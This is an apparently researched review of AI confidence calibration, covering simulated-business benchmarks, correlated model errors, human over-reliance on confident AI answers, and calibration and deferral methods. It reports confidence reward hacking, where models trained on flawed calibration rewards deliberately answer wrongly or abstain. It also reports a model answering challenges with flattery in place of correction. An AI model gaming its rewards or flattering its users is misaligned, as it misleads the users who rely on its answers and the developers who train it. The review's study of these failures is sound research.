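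Training for human approval may have had little to do with these results. Grady and colleagues did not compare assistants with their base models, or test any model before and after RLHF. The assistants' error was to trust miscalibrated probabilities from statistical programs they had written. Better instructions also helped, and when Claude Opus 4.6 was given the experts' checklist for judging strategies, it lost an average of only 0.7% over three runs, although it did not follow every item.

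### Simulated companies

Anyone betting against an efficient market has little chance of growing their money. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a setting where good decisions compound as well as bad ones. Twelve models each completed three one-year runs of a simulated start-up, beginning each run with $200,000. Completing work for a client builds trust, which can cut the work needed on later tasks by up to half. Missing a deadline incurs a penalty of 35% of the advertised fee and lowers the company's standing. Every completed task also permanently raises the payroll.

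Five models made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million. But GLM-5 lost more than half its money in KellyBench, so how well a model does when gains and losses compound depends heavily on whether the setting offers an advantage it can find.

In YC-Bench, about a third of clients offered attractive fees and then, once the model had accepted, increased the work until the deadline was almost impossible. Failing to spot these clients was the most common cause of bankruptcy, accounting for 47% of cases, and half the models accepted their tasks more often than they would have by choosing at random. This looks like overconfidence in attractive offers, but limited memory could also explain it. The models could see only their last 20 turns and had to rely on notes for anything earlier, and in two thirds of runs they kept no list of clients to avoid.

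Newer models produced larger gains in a similar test but still often went bankrupt. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), 16 models ran a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. The models could not see customer satisfaction, competitors kept improving, and the effects of spending could take weeks to appear. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. The table shows the three models with the highest final cash in any run and the three that never went bankrupt.

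| Model | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $0.08 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $0.04 million |

Chen and colleagues rank the models by their best run, which favours risk-taking, as expected gain does in the 55% bet. GPT-5.6 Sol comes second even though two of its three companies failed around day 190. An owner with only one company would care at least as much about the first column of figures. The three models that never went bankrupt still lost at least 63% of their starting cash.

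A fixed set of rules that used no language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any model did. The comparison favors the rules, because the researchers chose the rules' settings by trying many combinations in the simulation, while the models had to learn as they went.

The models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than three weak models that went bankrupt in every run. The forecasts were single figures without probabilities, so they provide little evidence about calibration. Like KellyBench, both simulations test planning, memory and tool use as well as judgement under uncertainty, and neither can show whether a particular stage of training caused a bankruptcy.

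### Errors that many copies share

The refund example assumed independent errors. But if one model decides all 10,000 cases, a misreading of one rule could affect thousands of them. Suppose the chance of error is still 2% per case, but the errors in any two cases have a correlation of 0.05. The expected number of errors is still 200, but the standard deviation rises from 14 to 313. Relative to its size, the total varies as much as it would with 20 independent decisions. If the errors were perfectly correlated, there would be a 98% chance of no errors and a 2% chance of 10,000 errors, which would cost $500,000.

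In each of these cases, answers given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time in the long run. A company that checked only calibration would therefore not learn whether to expect a few errors regularly or many errors at once on rare occasions.

Shared errors are especially dangerous when losses compound. Suppose a fund stakes 30% of its wealth in each round, split equally among 20 even-money bets that each have a 55% chance of winning. If the outcomes are independent, the fund grows by about 2.7% a round. If all 20 bets win or lose together, they amount to a single 30% bet, and the fund shrinks by 1.6% a round. In KellyBench, one Gemini 3.1 Pro run that lost all its money had at one point staked 38% of its funds on 13 simultaneous bets, all based on the output of one program. Any flaw in that program could have affected all 13.

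Running several different models would help only if they made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

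Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. Choosing the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore add less protection than it seems to. Some of the agreement could arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate out this effect.

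The most extreme cases of shared error come from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 of them. The models all gave the same wrong answer to one of the 160, and 36 of them did so on six more. With ten options per question, random choices would give the most popular wrong answer only about 23% of the votes. Near-unanimity can also mean that the answer key is wrong, so these few questions are weaker evidence than the averages over thousands.

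Agreement between models is therefore a poor check on a decision. Suppose a second model answers the same question as the first, and a case passes if their answers match. If the second model is wrong on 50% of the questions the first gets wrong, and the two agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, 30% of the first model's errors pass. If the second model were wrong on only 10% of those questions, and chose at random among three wrong answers, about 3% would pass. The 50% figure is invented, because Kim and colleagues report how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

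Copies of a single model are likely to share even more errors than different models do. Repeated sampling produces some variety, but disagreement among samples barely predicted errors in the assistants that Huang and colleagues tested. Post-training also tends to reduce this variety, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF did so. This loss of variety is the clearest link between preference training and the harm from repeated decisions, although none of these experiments measured losses across a large deployment.

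### When every employer uses a similar model

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgements would affect job applicants. They had 20 models score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model that ranked the applicants identically, 75% would get none.

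Some of this exclusion is correct, because some applicants are unsuitable for the job. The result also changes when firms have limited posts. In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept only one offer. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they preferred, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

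Firms fared worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, because the applicants people rated best were then less likely to find a job. They did best with the latest model from each company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety in that market, but it might not where a single shared error can cause an unrecoverable loss, because a higher average score does not make up for being unable to continue.

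## What people do with a confident answer

Errors like these do harm only if somebody acts on them, and most answers from assistants go to a person who is free to ignore them. People say in surveys that they want to keep that freedom, but in experiments they often accept wrong answers.

### Information, advice and decisions

In December 2025, YouGov asked two samples of about 1,200 US adults how much they trusted AI. For recommendations or information, 31% trusted it at least somewhat and 41% didn't. For making decisions or taking actions, the figures were 18% and 53%. Most (68%) said they would never trust AI to act for them unless they reviewed each action.

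Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July and August 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults about using AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision in these cases without human supervision, and about half wanted no AI involved. More would let it assist, such as 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

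People's use of AI follows a similar order. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), about four in ten US adults used chatbots to search for information, and a quarter or fewer used them for medical advice. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that only 17% of Dutch adults under 35, and 6% of those aged 55 and over, were likely to ask a chatbot for political advice. But people will delegate some decisions. MediaPost's *Consumers Turn To AI For Advice, Less For Management* describes a survey in which Americans were willing to hand over financial planning and holiday booking, but not choices about education or where to live.

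People trust AI less with decisions than with answers, but fewer than a third of respondents in YouGov's survey trusted its answers. Many people use the answers anyway. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 51% of US adults used AI for research, up from 37% in April 2025, while trust stayed flat.

Surveys also can't show what people do after reading an answer. Someone who insists on making the final decision may still adopt whatever the assistant wrote.

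### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether access to AI changes people's willingness to abstain. The researchers asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

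In the first experiment, people who could consult the AI declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people who couldn't. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead, and the figures were 3% and 44%. The researchers counted even a tentative guess, such as "green?", as an answer.

In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

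| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment rule repeated with each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI advice appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
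| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in these three experiments, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the AI must have led people to give up many answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

Confidence was higher with AI, while accuracy was lower. Unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, close to the 28% of questions they got right. Those with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. The paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the paid groups (37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it). In the unpaid groups, it was about two and a half times as high with AI.

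Paying for accuracy helped a little. When Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the payment rule with each question, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3. They also gave more correct answers and abstained more often. Paid participants with AI still got 76% of questions wrong in that experiment and lost an average of 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost about half a cent. The researchers had expected payment to increase abstention less when AI was available, but found no significant difference in any of the three experiments.

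### When the advice is usually right

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in abstention can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but participants had no way of knowing it was wrong. The payments set a decision threshold of 50%, and people with AI were on average far more confident than that. Their choices were consistent with their beliefs, as were those of some overconfident models in RiskEval, but the beliefs were badly wrong.

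The design also can't show the net effect of advice that is usually right. With a reliable assistant, answering more questions would often be an improvement. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly, although all three failed on the hardest question.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some problems and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no chatbot, these participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, a chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time would raise average accuracy.

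Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* similarly reports that ChatGPT users scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone but overestimated how well they had done.

Higher average accuracy is not enough when errors do serious harm. If an error loses 10 times as much as a right answer gains, an assistant must be right about 90.9% of the time for people who accept all its answers to break even. If it is right 90% of the time, they would do better to decline every answer. To benefit from the assistant, they have to recognise and decline at least some of its doubtful answers.

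### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can recognise doubtful answers. They showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They also measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities.

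The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. People also generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to better performance would guess too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

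Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them judge whether an answer was right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Across all three models, people trusted the long explanations most and the nine-word versions least, but they told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with both kinds.

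Wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest for answers that began "I am not sure" and highest for those that began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording always matched the model's own confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the ordinary explanations and separated right answers from wrong ones better. But nobody in the experiment actually used such an assistant.

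People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most participants knew too little about the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Readers who see a well-placed "I am not sure" know to check another source, but the participants had none. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a different experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence more clearly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

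Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound surer than the models' probabilities warrant. RLHF may have trained the models to produce the detailed, convincing answers that raters prefer. Or a model that has already written an answer may simply continue with text that fits it. The experiments did not test either possibility.

### Confidence that outlasts the AI

With repeated use, an AI's confidence can also affect how people judge their own work. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was a conventional classifier that displayed its confidence as a percentage, not a chatbot. It was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

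Participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer to the AI's afterwards. Their own accuracy averaged 64% and did not change significantly. The AI was well calibrated on average, but its level of confidence was too high for most participants' accuracy. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse.

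At the start, more accurate participants were slightly more confident than less accurate ones. That link was no longer detectable once the AI had appeared. The effect was similar whether people received advice from the AI, shared the decision with it or only watched it decide. Every group saw the AI, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the change.

Feedback reduced the drift toward the AI's confidence. Half the participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, and by the last stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

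Feedback may also teach people when to reject advice. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants were far more likely to override wrong answers when the researchers paid them for accuracy and gave them immediate feedback. The wrong answers still lowered their accuracy, and the separate effects of payment and feedback are unclear because the researchers introduced them together. Outside the laboratory, feedback on a medical or financial decision may take years.

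It is less clear whether trust recovers after a confident error. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants never learned during the task that the advice was wrong, and Li and colleagues' AI was equally accurate throughout. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people lost confidence in themselves when the AI's accuracy fell, apparently because they saw more joint decisions fail. If that is common, people may partly blame themselves for errors the AI caused.

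Using AI daily doesn't seem to teach people much about it either. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and all adults got 48%, about what guessing between two options would give. The survey can't show whether use made people more confident or confident people used AI more.

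### People who already have an opinion

AI advice can also lower confidence. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation with another person, participants predicted how much money that person had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI-generated, which the researchers had set above or below the prediction, and made a final prediction.

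Confidence fell after people saw the estimate, and fell further among those who rejected the estimate. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. These people used their own doubt sensibly. But no participant answered twice without receiving conflicting advice, so having to answer again may have caused part of the fall in confidence.

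In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, wrong advice made people much more confident. One possible reason is that Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants committed to a prediction before they saw the advice, while people answering the film questions could consult the AI before settling on an answer. The tasks also differed in other ways, and no experiment described here varied only when people saw the advice.

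The drawback of committing to an answer first is that people then tend to ignore good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

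Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a similar reluctance in an online fact-checking experiment. They attributed it more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI. They also found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. People can therefore rely too much on AI when they have no firm view and too little when they do.

### Reviewers who have already seen the answer

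Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes, but this works only if the reviewer can still doubt the answer after reading it. The film experiment in which advice appeared automatically gives a rough idea of the problem. Unpaid participants without AI answered correctly or declined to answer on 62% of the questions. As reviewers, they would have contradicted the AI's wrong answer in those cases or admitted that they couldn't confirm it. Unpaid participants who saw the AI's answer responded correctly or declined on 8% of the questions, and payment raised this only to 21%.

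These figures leave out wrong answers that differed from the AI's, which could also have alerted someone. A reviewer who says "I don't know" would delay some correct answers, but that doubt is useful because it shows the case needs someone with more knowledge. If the AI's answer removes the doubt, the reviewer approves the case, and the approval adds almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

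Asking the model to defend its answer may make things worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged output they thought was wrong. The model often responded with flattery and other persuasion instead of a correction. Axios also reports a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. This fits the film experiments, in which people relied on AI less when mistakes cost them money.

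### Review that keeps judgements separate

Berger and colleagues propose a form of review in which the AI's answer can't influence the reviewer. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

Suppose each case has two possible answers, people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. The final answer is then right with probability

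ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h).

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If each person's accuracy is h = 0.70 and the AI's is a = 0.77, the total is 0.81. A reviewer who approved everything the AI produced would leave accuracy at 0.77.

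Berger and colleagues tested the method by combining more than 41,000 existing judgements from 1,229 people. It was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.5 points. For expert dermatologists, it raised accuracy by 3 points over ordinary AI advice, while adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy.

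The gain comes mainly from using the AI's correct answers more often. Compared with people who saw the AI's advice, the method was 10 points more accurate when the AI was right but 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was right in 77% of cases. People and the AI often made the same mistakes, and the second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. The method is therefore a poor choice if the AI's mistakes do much more harm than other errors. It also did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

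The method also takes more work, since a person has to judge every case and a second person has to settle 22% to 49% of them. Encouraging reviewers to be critical takes less work. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This evidence is valuable because it comes from people doing their normal jobs.

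In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. This would save labour, and reviewers would rarely see the confident predictions that make them try less hard. But a model that is nearly certain of everything would send almost nothing to reviewers.

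## Ways to obtain calibrated confidence

Sending only doubtful cases to people works if the model is less confident in answers that are more likely to be wrong. Developers can train a model to express confidence this way, or adjust its confidence after training. Both methods require a record of which answers were correct.

### Paying for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) adds a Brier score to the right-or-wrong reward of RLVR. In this method, which comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model gives an answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

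R − (q − R)²,

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. That expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 at a stated confidence of 70% and 0.40 at 100%.

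A guess still earns slightly more than "I don't know", because its expected reward, p², is above zero whenever it has any chance of being right. But an honest guess comes with low confidence, so a reader can discard it. RLCR differs from PPO-M and PPO-C, the two repairs to preference rewards, in using correct answers, and from DCPO in using a proper scoring rule.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the information it needed. They tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar tasks in trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second model they trained to judge the RLVR model's answers.

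| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | New tasks accuracy | New tasks calibration error | New tasks AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

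On questions like those it was trained on, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On new tasks, its calibration error was lower than RLVR's but still large, at 0.21. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, it stated about 77% confidence on average but was right 56% of the time. RLCR's advantage over the separate classifier on new tasks is mostly in telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

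The claim in the paper's abstract that ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) hurts calibration holds for the new tasks but not for HotpotQA, where RLVR lowered the base model's calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 as accuracy rose.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence, but the reward matters more than the analysis. When the RLCR model was told to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. The RLVR model's error fell only to 0.34 when it was asked for the same analysis.

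A similar experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The error on unfamiliar tasks again stayed high, at 0.25. Some of this overconfidence can be detected without knowing the correct answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question on new tasks, the model's confidence in answers that could not all be true often added up to more than 100%.

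### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to the RLCR formula can make it profitable to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier penalty to get better calibration. A model that states honest confidence now expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly zero, because the model said it would be wrong and it was. On any question that it has less than an even chance of getting right, the model therefore earns more by not trying. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. If the developer uses the log score instead of the Brier score, the model does better to give up whenever its chance is below about 65%.

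Their condition for avoiding the problem applies to any reward that makes honest confidence the best policy. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model with a chance c of being right expects

c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c).

As c rises, the expected reward changes at the rate f(c) − g(c), because the other terms of the derivative cancel when honest confidence is optimal. Being right more often therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as f(c) is at least g(c) at every level of confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the developer only has to check that a right answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence. In RLCR both earn 0, so the condition is just met. With the doubled penalty, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, so the condition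 fails.

Tan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards and measured how many questions it got right. The table shows some of the results. The version of HotpotQA they used has two paragraphs removed at random, and BigMath and DeepMath are sets of math problems.

| Reward | Meets the condition | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
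| Right or wrong only | Yes | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | Yes | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Brier penalty doubled | No | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Log score in place of Brier | No | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier score alone | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | Yes | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost more than half its accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions but only about a sixth on easy ones, as the calculation predicts. On DeepMath it gave up almost completely. It should also have given up on many hard BigMath problems, but its accuracy there barely changed, so a model does not always learn the behavior that a bad incentive rewards. The hybrid reward meets the condition for a sound incentive, yet the model trained on it still lost 20 points on easy DeepMath problems.

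Some of the "hacking" was fairly honest, because the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues count this as a wrong answer, but a reader would take it as abstention. The doubled penalty in effect trains the model to abstain when its confidence is below 50%. Results on DeepMath suffered because the model abstained on nearly every problem, including ones it could have solved.

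Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, where a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at a target of t. The RLCR reward equals the score a model would get on average if the target were drawn at random after the model stated its confidence, and its answer counted only if that confidence exceeded the target. Low targets are more likely to be drawn, and only 1% of draws are above 0.9.

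RLCR therefore gives a model little incentive to state its confidence precisely near certainty. Stating 99% when the true chance is 95% lowers the expected reward by only (0.99 − 0.95)² = 0.0016. If an error loses 50 times what a right answer gains, the decision threshold is about 98%, so this overstatement would lead someone to act when they should abstain. The log score penalizes such overstatement more heavily. Tan and colleagues found no hacking with a log-score weight of about 0.19, which meets their condition if confidence stays above roughly 0.5%. At that weight, the same overstatement lowers the expected reward by 0.0078, about five times as much.

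### Correcting confidence after training

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still adjust the confidence it reports. The usual methods fit a curve to a calibration set, which is a collection of answers whose correctness is known. Temperature scaling replaces a confidence c with

σ(logit(c)/T), where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c))

and σ is the logistic function used earlier for reward models. A temperature T above 1 moves every value towards 50%. With T = 2, for example, 90% becomes 75%. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

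σ(a × logit(c) + b).

Platt scaling adds a constant b, so it can move confidence from one side of 50% to the other, which temperature scaling cannot do. For example, if a model is right a quarter of the time when its confidence is 90%, Platt scaling can lower that confidence to 25%, while raising the temperature T can only bring it closer to 50%.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) found that this limit matters for small models. The study tested 11 open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of the science questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

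Both methods keep answers in the same order as long as a is positive, so neither changes AUROC. Gemma3-1B's AUROC on the science questions was 0.516 both before and after correction. From its corrected confidence, a user can learn that the model is usually wrong but can barely tell which answers are right, as with the flat assistant in the earlier example. Only a better signal, such as the one RLCR is meant to train, can improve the order.

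Temperature scaling also has to be fitted to the particular model and task. Across the 14 model-task pairs it could correct, the average calibration error was 0.157 with one shared temperature, 0.155 with a separate temperature for each task, and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each pair. Larger models needed less correction, but mainly because they were right more often. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every model size.

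A single confidence score for a whole answer may be too coarse, since an answer can contain three true claims and a false one. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) split answers into single claims, had a model rate each one, and applied the same kinds of scaling to the ratings. For GPT-4o, this gave a calibration error of 0.006 on trivia but 0.412 on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o confidently asserted many of the misconceptions it tests for. Temperature scaling of the whole answer gave a lower error on TruthfulQA, 0.118.

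The wording of an answer also has to convey the corrected confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate by Platt scaling, and looks up hedging phrases that match the result. A language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. The method cut calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used for fitting. However, language models judged how confident each phrase sounds, and people may read the phrases differently.

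### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A calibrated confidence of 90% is estimated from limited data and may be wrong. Shen therefore tests each confidence threshold before letting the model answer without a person above it. The developer sets a limit on the error rate, such as 20%, and looks at the calibration answers whose confidence is above a candidate threshold. Suppose k of these n answers are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would occur only 5% of the time. If this bound is within the limit, the threshold passes. If several thresholds pass, the developer uses the lowest, which lets the model answer the most cases.

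Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one with too high an error rate passes by luck, so the method divides the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. With that correction, there is at most a 5% chance that the chosen threshold's true error rate exceeds the limit. If no threshold passes, every case goes to a person.

The guarantee requires a lot of data when the stakes are high. If all n answers are right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 1.5% for 200 answers. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 consecutive right answers at one preset threshold, or 597 if the developer chooses among 20 thresholds.

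Shen used 200 calibration questions for each task. At a limit of 20%, three of the 22 pairs of model and task passed.

| Model | Task | Questions answered without a person | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The first two passed mainly because the models were accurate enough to answer nearly everything. Only the third result depends much on confidence.

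No pair passed at a limit of 10%. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answers all 200 calibration questions can make at most about 24 errors to pass at 20% and about 8 to pass at 10%. The best model had an error rate of 8% on the science questions, or about 16 errors in 200. The test can also reject a model that is good enough. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly but did not pass at 20%. It would average about 22 errors in 200 questions, so a slightly unlucky calibration set could explain the failure.

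The limit applies to the average error rate over all the answers the model is allowed to give, so one type of case could have a far higher error rate without the certificate showing it.

### When the cases change

The guarantee assumes that each new case is an independent draw from the same population as the calibration cases. If cases come in related groups, such as many claims from the same storm, 200 of them contain less information than 200 independent ones. If the population changes, the guarantee on the error rate no longer applies.

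Shen tested a change of population by applying thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA, with a 20% limit on the error rate. All five models exceeded the limit, including Qwen2.5-14B at 21.3% and Llama3.1-8B at 49.6%. Fitting a new temperature on TruthfulQA lowered Gemma3-12B's error rate from 32.6% to 20.9%, but the model then answered only 35% of the questions. Refitting did not help Llama3.1-8B, whose confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on that task.

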